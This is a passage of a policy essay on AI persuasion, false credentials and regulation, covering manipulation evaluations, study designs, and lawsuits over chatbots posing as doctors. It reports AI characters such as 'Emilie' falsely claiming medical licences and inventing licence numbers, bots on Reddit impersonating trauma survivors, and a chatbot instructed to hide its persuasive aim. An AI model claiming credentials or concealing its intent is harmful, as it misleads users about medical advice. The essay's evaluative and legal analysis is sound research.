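In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its process for managing severe risks from new models. It moved the topic to its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and rejects this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Investigations may catch people who use a false identity, but they do not measure how much the identity adds to persuasion.

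Google, by contrast, has added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework sets an exploratory threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation that includes independent external testing. xAI also assesses harmful manipulation, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

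*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model. The model had the same kind of hidden goal in both groups, but the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, with one group and not to deceive the other. A third group read information cards instead.

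The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies about policy when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. Yet it often changed minds about equally well with and without those instructions. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people believe afterwards. The count also covers only eight tactics, including guilt, false promises and pressure to conform, and excludes falsely claiming to be a doctor.

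The control cards in Akbulut and colleagues' study unintentionally varied the apparent speaker. The health cards presented their content as reviews from a focus group, the finance cards as analysts' views, and the policy cards as opinions from search results. The AI had its smallest advantage over the cards in health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the reviews may have appealed to people more than the other sources did, which would have made the AI look weaker by comparison. They also mention other explanations, including the model's safeguards on health topics. If they are right about the reviews, the apparent source of the cards affected the result of a safety evaluation.

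That evaluation used only text. Helen King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and image inputs next. A voice or moving face would make a borrowed identity easier to test, but comparing speech with text would not test it, because the voice could be anyone's.

Anthropic's 2024 study, *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*, compared arguments by humans and models by measuring people's agreement with a claim before and after they read one. An outside evaluation, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tests whether a model will try to persuade at all, which is easier to measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 almost never tried when the topic was uncontroversially harmful, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Researchers could use the same method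 to check whether a model will claim a medical licence when a character description tells it to, as "Emilie" allegedly did.

AISI's Human Influence team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Its first example of AI-enabled influence is state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the persuader had no stated identity, so they cannot show how much a false identity helps.

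### Crossing the cue with the accuracy of the advice

A better test would vary two things independently: whether the assistant has the cue and whether its advice is right. This gives four groups, or cells. Let R be the percentage of right advice that people accept and W the percentage of wrong advice, with a 1 for the groups that see the cue and a 0 for those that don't. The main outcome is then:

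change in discernment = (R₁ − W₁) − (R₀ − W₀)

A negative result means the cue made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. In the invented example of the adviser with a doctor's title, the result is (90 − 65) − (80 − 40), or −15 points.

Each participant would answer a question, say how confident she is, read the assistant's advice and answer again. The first answer separates people the advice persuaded from those who already agreed with it. Participants should not learn the correct answers until the end, because feedback would change how much they trust the later advice.

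The advice has to be word for word the same with and without the credibility cue, such as a title, so researchers should write or generate it beforehand. Right and wrong answers should also match in length and number of claims. Fixed text rules out a real conversation, so a second experiment could let the model talk freely, and researchers could then check whether its arguments changed along with the title.

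The comparison also has to change only one thing about the speaker. If one group reads advice from "an AI" and another reads it from "Dr Patel", the speakers differ both in having a medical title and in seeming human. Evaluators can isolate the effect of the borrowed title by telling everyone that an AI wrote the advice and showing half of them a doctor's name and photo. To test impersonation, they can instead lead some participants to believe that a human doctor wrote it. For a celebrity's face, the right comparison is a stranger's face of the same quality, because a comparison with an empty text box would mix the effect of fame with the effect of showing any face.

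Patients and health workers should both take part, because the official voice that helped health workers in Rajasthan may not help patients.

Half the advice in such an experiment would be wrong, probably far more than in a real product. The researchers should report all four acceptance rates so that others can work out the cue's effect at a real assistant's accuracy.

### How many people the test needs

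By convention, an experiment should have 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of the expected size four times out of five. A 5% two-sided test would also report an effect in one direction or the other 5% of the time when there was none. With these standards, the number of people in each arm needed to detect a change from one acceptance rate, p₀, to another, p₁, is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

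The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. If acceptance of wrong advice rises from 50% to 60%, n is 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385.

Measuring a change in discernment takes more people because it combines four uncertain percentages instead of two. The table assumes each person judges one piece of advice.

| What the experiment should detect | People per group | Total |
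|---|---|---|
| Cue raises acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 60% | 385 | 770 |
| Cue raises acceptance of wrong advice 10 points more than right advice | About 780 in each of four cells | About 3,100 |
| Cue adds 3 points to an attitude shift (standard deviation 25) | About 1,090 | About 2,180 |

The second row assumes that acceptance rates are near 50%, where estimates are least precise. If people accepted 80% of the right advice with or without the cue, about 640 people per cell would be enough. Detecting an effect half as large, 5 points, would take four times as many people. Wadhwa and colleagues had about 35 wrong answers for each voice, so they could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 33 points or more.

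Giving each person several questions greatly reduces the number of people the test needs. If everyone judges five right answers and five wrong ones, and people's underlying discernment has a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment would need only about 190 people with the cue and 190 without. It should still draw on a large pool of questions, or the result may hold only for the ten the researchers chose.

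AISI could add an attitude test to a design like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used. The comparison between the normal AI and the slowed-down one included about 1,400 conversations and had a margin of error of about 1.4 points. A cue arm of that size would probably detect a 2-point effect, which is enough to detect a bonus like the one Ballot and colleagues found but not one as small as 1 point.

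### False credentials and debriefing

A researcher who gives a chatbot a false medical licence deceives the participants, who may still believe wrong advice after the study ends. A 2025 University of Zurich experiment handled deception badly. The researchers secretly put AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

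404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that some accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* adds that the AI sometimes invented whole families to give an argument more weight.

In a statement that 9to5Mac published, the researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, the university's ethics board had approved values-based arguments, but the study went further. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated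 posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. Reddit considered legal action, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

Those results would probably have shown little about the effect of borrowed identity anyway. The AI claimed an identity in only some of its comments, and comparing those comments with the rest would have mixed the effect of claiming to be a counsellor with the effects of differences in topic and argument.

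The researchers' defence has some force, because people who know a counsellor is fake will not react as they would to a real one. But participants can agree to be deceived without knowing how. A consent form could warn them that some advice and some descriptions of speakers may be false, and that they will learn which at the end. The warning might make them more careful than usual and hide part of the cue's effect, but it need not ruin the experiment. Jones and colleagues warned their participants that the adviser could be wrong, and many still followed its advice.

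Akbulut and colleagues reduced the risk by inventing the supplements and investment funds, so that nobody could later buy the wrong one. But participants know nothing about invented products, so a test that uses only these cannot show whether existing knowledge protects people. As a compromise, researchers could ask low-stakes questions with known answers, such as how to store leftover rice, provided they corrected every wrong answer the same day.

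Their debriefing included a video, written instructions and a compulsory quiz. A quiz can confirm that people understood the correction, but information they know to be false may still influence them. Researchers who use wrong health advice should therefore ask the original questions again after the debriefing and some weeks later, and compare the answers with those of people who never saw the advice. If the false beliefs persist, the study has harmed its participants and should stop.

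### The case against adding cue arms

Cost is the weakest objection to a single test. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. If each session took 20 minutes, 3,100 people would cost about £12,400, plus recruitment fees and staff time.

The number of possible cues is a bigger problem. A laboratory could test doctors, nurses, film stars, dead relatives and neighbours, each in text, voice and video. Testing ten cues would require 22 cells, even if all ten shared the same two comparison cells. It would also create ten chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the number of people needed per cell by about 70%. The study would then need about 29,000 people, more than a third of the number AISI's team has studied in two years. Results from one country also might not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed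 from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

A ranking of cues by persuasiveness would also help scammers. AISI already withholds most transcripts from the experiments with debaters and canvassers, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

Developers can also object that a famous face is not part of the model they are trying to measure. If a model crosses a safety threshold only when it looks like Hugh Jackman, the result reflects Jackman's credibility more than the model's ability to persuade. Someone could put the same face on a weaker model, and changing the face between tests would make it hard to tell whether a new model was more persuasive than the last.

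Safety evaluations already test models with some additions. Google writes in its framework that it tries to test models with the extra tools and computing power that future systems built on them will probably have. A face or title is a similar addition when companies already sell assistants that have one. Developers could keep the plain-text test for comparing models and add a test with these cues for uses they expect, such as a health assistant with a doctor's name.

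Laboratories may not have to test the effect of a title for every release. If a title adds about 3 points to the persuasiveness of weak and strong models alike, the effect comes from how the chatbot is presented, and the companies that attach titles to chatbots are better placed to deal with it than the laboratories. If stronger models gain more from the same title, the test belongs in the laboratories' own evaluations. Detecting a 3-point difference in the title's effect between two models would take about 2,180 people in each of four groups (each model with and without the title), or roughly 8,700 in all, which is fewer than Google DeepMind recruited to test Gemini 3 Pro.

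## Rules on AI that claims human authority

Lawmakers have acted without waiting for an experiment that tests whether a doctor's title makes people more likely to believe an AI's wrong advice. Several American states forbid AI systems to claim a professional licence, older laws protect people whose faces and voices companies copy, and the European Union requires providers to tell users when they are talking to a machine. Some of these rules would be worth having even if signs of human authority persuaded nobody. But a rule meant to stop people from believing wrong answers has to change what they believe, and the experiments on persuasion give some idea of which rules might do that.

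### False professional claims

The Pennsylvania Department of State sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 1 May 2026. Its investigator had searched the site for "psychiatry" and picked "Emilie", a character with about 45,500 user interactions by mid-April. According to the complaint, when he described his symptoms, the character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess if medication might help, and it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

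A patient who asks for a licence number is being careful, because a real one lets her look the doctor up. If she doesn't look it up, an invented number will reassure her even though she was trying to check. The experiments on expert labels tested titles and short descriptions, so they give little idea of how much a false number adds to persuasion.

The state is relying on its Medical Practice Act, which predates chatbots. The Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth as authorized" to practise it, through a title or in any other way. A court can stop unlawful practice without proof that it injured anyone, so the state does not have to show that any user believed Emilie. The complaint asks the court to order the company to cease and desist, but does not ask for damages. The state's Shapiro Administration announced that it was also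 seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the company responds that users create the characters for entertainment and role-play. Disclaimers in the chat say that the characters are not real people, and that users should treat everything they say as fiction and not rely on them for professional advice. The case appears to be unresolved. Cooley's account of 25 June mentions no ruling, and neither does *AI in Health Care*, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote after a related suit in late July.

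It is unresolved whether the company or a user made the claim. A lawyer who spoke to TechTarget expects the company to cite Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If a user wrote the character's description, that defence seems to fit it better than it fits the licence number, which the company's own model generated.

Other services besides Character.AI have this problem. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a test of ten popular companion and role-play services by the news organisation Spotlight PA. A reporter chose or created a doctor character, listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. "Dr. Jenna", a Talkie character with more than 37,000 "connectors",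 gave the number "12345".

The Replika character at first said it couldn't give medical advice, and supplied a license number only after the reporter told the character it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances. Kindroid told Spotlight PA that a model playing a physician invents a plausible number just as it would invent a patient's history, and cannot look anything up in the state's registry. That explanation is probably accurate, and it is a good reason not to let the model answer requests for a license number.

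California has a rule specifically for AI. According to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), it was already a crime for an unlicensed person to use words or letters that imply authority to practise a health profession. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that the bill applies such prohibitions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the terms in its advertising or its "functionality". Including functionality matters because characters like Emilie make their claims in conversation, which a rule on advertising might not reach. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*.

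People suing OpenAI are now testing how far that law goes. The family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, sued in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, and one of their claims is that its medical advice appeared to come from someone with a licence. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version it no longer offers, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

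In July a pastor named Winters filed a similar suit. According to ArentFox Schiff, he alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous-system disorder, drew up a recovery plan and used his religious beliefs to strengthen his trust in it. In July 2025 he had a near-fatal pulmonary embolism, which his doctors attributed to the long immobility the plan involved. The California law became operative nearly six months later, which may weaken his claim under it. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports another suit, over mental health advice.

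As the two accounts describe them, neither the Nelson suit nor the Winters suit depends on a false name or licence number. A court may therefore have to decide whether detailed personal advice can by itself imply a licence. If so, a law about titles would also cover a chatbot that sounds like a doctor but uses its own name. Otherwise the law wouldn't apply, though OpenAI could still be liable for bad advice on other grounds, such as defective design.

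Other states go further than banning AI's claims to human authority. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The 2025 Illinois law stops companies from offering therapy by AI, but licensed therapists may still use AI for support tasks. Delaware has combined the two approaches in a new law that, Cooley reports, bars any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse" and from practising medicine.

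There is only weak evidence that banning AI from using professional titles would reduce belief in wrong answers. Expert labels change beliefs less consistently than they change ratings of advice, and the "AI nurse" title did not improve even the ratings. The case for banning AI therapy does not depend on the effect of titles, because the ban also covers chatbots that people over-trust without a professional title. But it also removes good advice, and some of the people who lose it will have no therapist to turn to.

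A better argument for banning false licence claims is that they damage a signal other people need. As in the invented example of 100 advisers, even a little copying can make a title much less informative. That harms real doctors and their patients even if most Character.AI users never believed the claims. The ban also puts very little burden on honest companies, since nobody who wants a true answer benefits from an invented licence number.

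The title "doctor" may also lead people to overestimate an AI's accuracy. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that common language models gave an accurate diagnosis about 76% of the time in a study she co-wrote. She said their error rate was more than double the average physician's. Someone who takes the title literally will therefore expect fewer than half as many mistakes as the models make.

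### A real person's face or voice

Scammers can impersonate a real doctor instead of inventing a psychiatrist. *The BMJ*, a medical journal, reported in 2024 that faked videos of British television doctors, including Hilary Jones, were selling supposed remedies for conditions such as high blood pressure on social media. Athni (2026) classifies such fakes in *Classifying Physician Deepfakes*. These adverts borrow the credibility of both a profession and a familiar face. Because viewers think they are watching the real person, the weak effects found when cloned voices were given to characters that listeners knew were artificial are a poor guide to how persuasive these adverts are.

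In the United States, people whose voice or likeness is copied get their rights mainly from state law. California lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice or likeness to sell something without their consent. When Bette Midler turned down a Ford commercial in the 1980s, the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that Midler could sue under California law even though the ad didn't use her actual voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, explicitly covers a person's voice, including simulations of it.

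European countries rely on national laws about a person's image and on data protection law. Since 1907, Germany has generally required consent to publish a recognisable picture of someone, with exceptions for news and some other purposes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, treats a recording of an identifiable person's face or voice as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for using it.

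Likeness laws protect or compensate the person depicted. Jones could object to a fake Jones, but a viewer who bought the pills could not sue over his likeness and would have to rely on consumer law. Nobody can bring a likeness claim over a computer-generated doctor who resembles no one. If viewers are persuaded mainly by the white coat, a scammer can avoid likeness claims by using an invented doctor and still keep most of the persuasive effect.

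The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has had an impersonation rule in force since April 2024. The rule forbids posing as a business or government body or falsely claiming a connection with one. That would cover a chatbot that pretends to speak for a hospital. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. Without that extension, an advert that impersonates only an individual doctor falls outside the rule, although the FTC can still act under its general power over deceptive practices.

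Another FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans testimonials from people who don't exist or who never used the product. The agency can use it directly against an AI influencer who claims that a skin cream cured her acne.

### What consent leaves out

Suppose a dermatologist licenses her face to a company that sells a skin-care assistant. The contract settles her claim against the company but does not make the assistant better at spotting melanoma. Users see the same face whether or not she signed a contract, so a licensed copy of her should mislead them about as much as an unlicensed one.

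Newer likeness laws do not fill this gap, because legislators wrote them to protect performers. A California law in force since January 2025 voids some contract terms that let a digital replica replace a performer's own work, if the terms don't give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate them. Actors may badly need that protection, but it does not help someone who asks an actor's replica about a drug interaction.

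The FTC's Endorsement Guides are the agency's interpretation of the law on deceptive advertising, not binding rules, and they apply whether or not the endorser consented. If an advertiser presents an endorser as an expert, the endorser must have that expertise and have used it to evaluate the product. The advertiser may keep using a celebrity's or expert's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe the endorser still holds the views in the advert.

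A digital twin fits these requirements badly. The dermatologist could exercise her expertise by testing the assistant on 500 questions before letting it use her face. But she can't hold a view on an answer it will generate next month, and the company may have replaced the underlying model by then. It is also unclear when a twin's answer counts as advertising. A recommendation to buy the company's cream probably does. Advice about a mole seems more like the product itself, and if so, only the general law on deception applies.

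A contract could let the dermatologist inspect a sample of conversations every month and withdraw her face if the error rate rose. Her continued consent would then give users some evidence of the assistant's reliability. Likeness law leaves such terms to the parties, and a film star's agent has more reason to negotiate over money than over error rates.

### Telling people what they are talking to

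Disclosure rules leave the cue of human authority in place but give users more information. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The article also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio or video that resemble real people or things, to disclose that the content is artificial. A licensed AI twin of a celebrity would usually need this disclosure. An invented doctor might not count as a deepfake, because she resembles no existing person.

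Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested the reasoning behind the first paragraph in the week before it applied. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy with a chatbot that presented itself as campaign outreach. The researchers chose 60 policy positions on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in the 2025 levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues. They also used that study's most effective prompt, which told the model to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

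The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone and had no information about which notice a participant had seen. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card labeled "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

| What participants saw | Shift in attitude (0–100 scale) |
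|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

After adjustment for the policy and other differences, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any difference within 3.7 points as practically equivalent, so this is better evidence that the label had no practical effect than a non-significant result alone would be. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warm or manipulative the chatbot seemed. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of that group remembered it afterwards.

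The label told participants nothing new, since 98% to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label. This limits what can be concluded from this experiment about Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which exempts providers from telling people they are talking to an AI when that is obvious. The rule should matter most when people would otherwise think they were talking to a human, since the supposed humans in the experiment by Ballot and colleagues persuaded more than the acknowledged AI.

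Telling people about the chatbot's intent and instructions worked much better, reducing persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 policies. Participants given this information were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them and argued back more in their heads. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure.

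However, the third group learned the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim all at once. The instruction to hide the aim is unusually damning, and a company writing its own notice would surely choose gentler words. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the effect may also fade as people get used to such notices, and that a notice's accuracy depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. They want any disclosure to be binding and open to audit. They suggest following the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires adverts to name their sponsors and, where they use personal data to target people, to explain how.

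A smaller shift also doesn't show that people became more discerning. The policies had no right answer, so participants may have discounted accurate claims as much as inaccurate ones. A health department that disclosed the same things about a chatbot promoting vaccination might persuade fewer people to get vaccinated. Participants who saw the full disclosure also judged the campaign's methods more harshly and supported stronger penalties against it, so an honest campaign would have a reason to keep its notice as short as the law allowed.

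An AI label does even less to correct a false credential. If a character were introduced as "Dr. Emilie, an AI psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania", the AI label would be accurate but the claim to a licence would still be false. Governor Shapiro's 2026 proposals include periodic reminders that users are not talking to a human. These could help a lonely teenager who has forgotten this after months of conversation. But an adult who already knows it is a chatbot may still think it knows medicine, and the reminders don't address that belief.

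### Free expression, fiction and expert brands

In the United States, free expression is the most serious legal obstacle to such rules. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The judge let the case proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that such output is speech. In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech organisation FIRE criticises her analysis as cursory. The company later settled, which left the central legal question unresolved, according to heise online's *Can a chatbot pose as a doctor?*

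The critics have a point. People use chatbots to write, argue and learn, and a rule that treated all chatbot output as a mere product could let a government suppress ideas it disliked. Falsehood alone does not remove protection either. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. But the leading opinion distinguished that law from laws against fraud and impersonating officials, which prevent more specific harms. A chatbot that falsely claims a medical licence while discussing someone's symptoms seems closer to fraud or impersonation than to lying about a medal.

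Rules against AI claiming human authority are easier to defend on free-speech grounds than rules against AI giving advice. California's law lets a chatbot explain what lithium does as long as nothing implies that the explanation comes from a licensed person. A ban on AI therapy restricts the conversation itself and requires someone to distinguish therapy from sympathy. Requiring a political campaign to publish its instructions to an AI would compel political speech. American courts have been more tolerant of compelled disclosure in commerce, where the facts are plain and uncontroversial, than in politics.

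Fiction is harder to dismiss as a defence than the Pennsylvania complaint suggests. A novelist can give a psychiatrist a degree and a licence number, and readers of an interactive story may want the same. Emilie's description even casts the user as her patient. Cooley notes that disclaimers may not be enough, and that regulators may use them as evidence that a company knew the law. But disclaimers work well on novels, and most adults who use role-play sites know what they are doing.

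A user can start a conversation with an AI character as a game and later ask it for real help. The character can contradict the general notice at the top of the screen, as when one answered a direct question with "I actually am licensed in PA". Kraschnewski doubts that such disclaimers get through to users, and a small warning icon had little effect in Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health advice.

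A narrower rule could let the story continue until the user asks whether the doctor is real or licensed, or describes symptoms as their own. The service would then have to answer outside the fiction. Some players would find this irritating, and the system would sometimes treat a question asked in character as sincere. But interrupting a scene is less serious than the risk that a depressed person will think a doctor has assessed him.

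The strongest practical argument against a broad ban is that some expert-branded tools are useful. A hospital may want to put its logo on an assistant that answers questions from its own leaflets, and a doctor may want to build one from years of her own replies to patients. In Rajasthan, health workers were better at rejecting wrong advice when it was written in the health department's official voice. A ban on all institutional cues would have removed the version that helped them most.

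Rules should distinguish true statements about who backs an AI tool from false ones about what the tool is. For example, a tool might truthfully call itself "an AI assistant that Dr Patel tested and supervises", but it would be false for it to say "I am Dr Patel". Delaware's ban on titles for nonhuman entities draws roughly this line, though courts will have to decide how it applies to product names that contain the word "doctor". Even a true statement may mislead, because patients who see a hospital's logo may assume that the hospital checks every answer.

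### Banning, disclosing or testing

Depending on the cue, legislators could ban it, require companies to disclose more about it, or let companies use it only after they show that the system is accurate enough.

| Approach | Example in force | Likely effect on belief | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the cue | California's AB 489 | Keeps titles informative; small or uncertain effect on any one answer | Leaves over-trust in plainly labelled chatbots |
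| Disclose that it is an AI | Article 50(1) | Almost none when people already know; possibly some when they don't | Gives no information about accuracy or aims |
| Disclose intent and instructions | No general rule for chatbots in the EU | About half the persuasion in one experiment | May reduce belief in true claims too |
| Require evidence of accuracy | Parts of medical device law | Makes the trust better deserved, even if the cue still persuades | Costly, and out of date when the model changes |

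Only the last approach addresses reliability directly. Suppose a doctor's title raises acceptance of right answers from 80% to 90% and of wrong ones from 40% to 65%, as in the invented example used to define discernment. At the 76% accuracy in Kraschnewski's study, the title would lead users to accept 76 more right answers and 60 more wrong ones per 1,000. If the law allowed the title only at 88% accuracy, roughly a physician's level by her comparison, users would accept 88 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. They would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but half as many would be harmed by accepting wrong answers because of the title, assuming the acceptance rates stayed the same.

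American law already has a version of this for medical devices. Cooley explains that software intended to diagnose or treat disease can count as a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Whatever a company calls its product, the agency can infer the intended use from the design, the adverts and the company's statements. A chatbot marketed as a doctor who can assess you for medication might therefore fall under rules that can require evidence of safety and effectiveness. The FDA has so far left most enforcement against chatbots to the states, which Cooley attributes to timing and limited resources. Utah has taken a more cooperative approach, agreeing to give the mental health app ElizaChat regulatory flexibility if it operates on set terms.

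The testing need not be expensive. If a system's true error rate is 8%, a test of about 360 questions would have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the rate is below 12%. Checking for rare, dangerous errors takes more questions. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a tester would need about 3,000 answers with no dangerous ones among them. The company would have to repeat the testing for each field in which it used the cue and whenever it replaced the model. The cost would burden small firms more than OpenAI.

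What the test measures matters more. ArentFox Schiff describes a randomised study from the Oxford Internet Institute in which chatbots identified the right condition in 94% of cases when researchers gave them full clinical details. Members of the public who used chatbots on such cases chose the right course of action less than half the time, partly because they left out symptoms and the chatbots didn't ask about them. A system could pass an exam with 94% and still deserve much less trust than its title invites. The test therefore has to include ordinary users, and it should record what they do with both right and wrong answers.

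Bans, disclosure and testing can work together. False claims to hold a licence have no honest use, so a ban suits them. A chatbot built to sell something or win a vote can be accurate but one-sided, so users need to know its aim. A tool that carries a hospital's logo or a consenting doctor's face is better suited to testing, because it may be good.

A chatbot that can invent a licence number can also invent a number for a certificate of accuracy. The regulator would therefore have to publish a register, and app stores or browsers would have to show the result outside the chat window, where the model cannot write.
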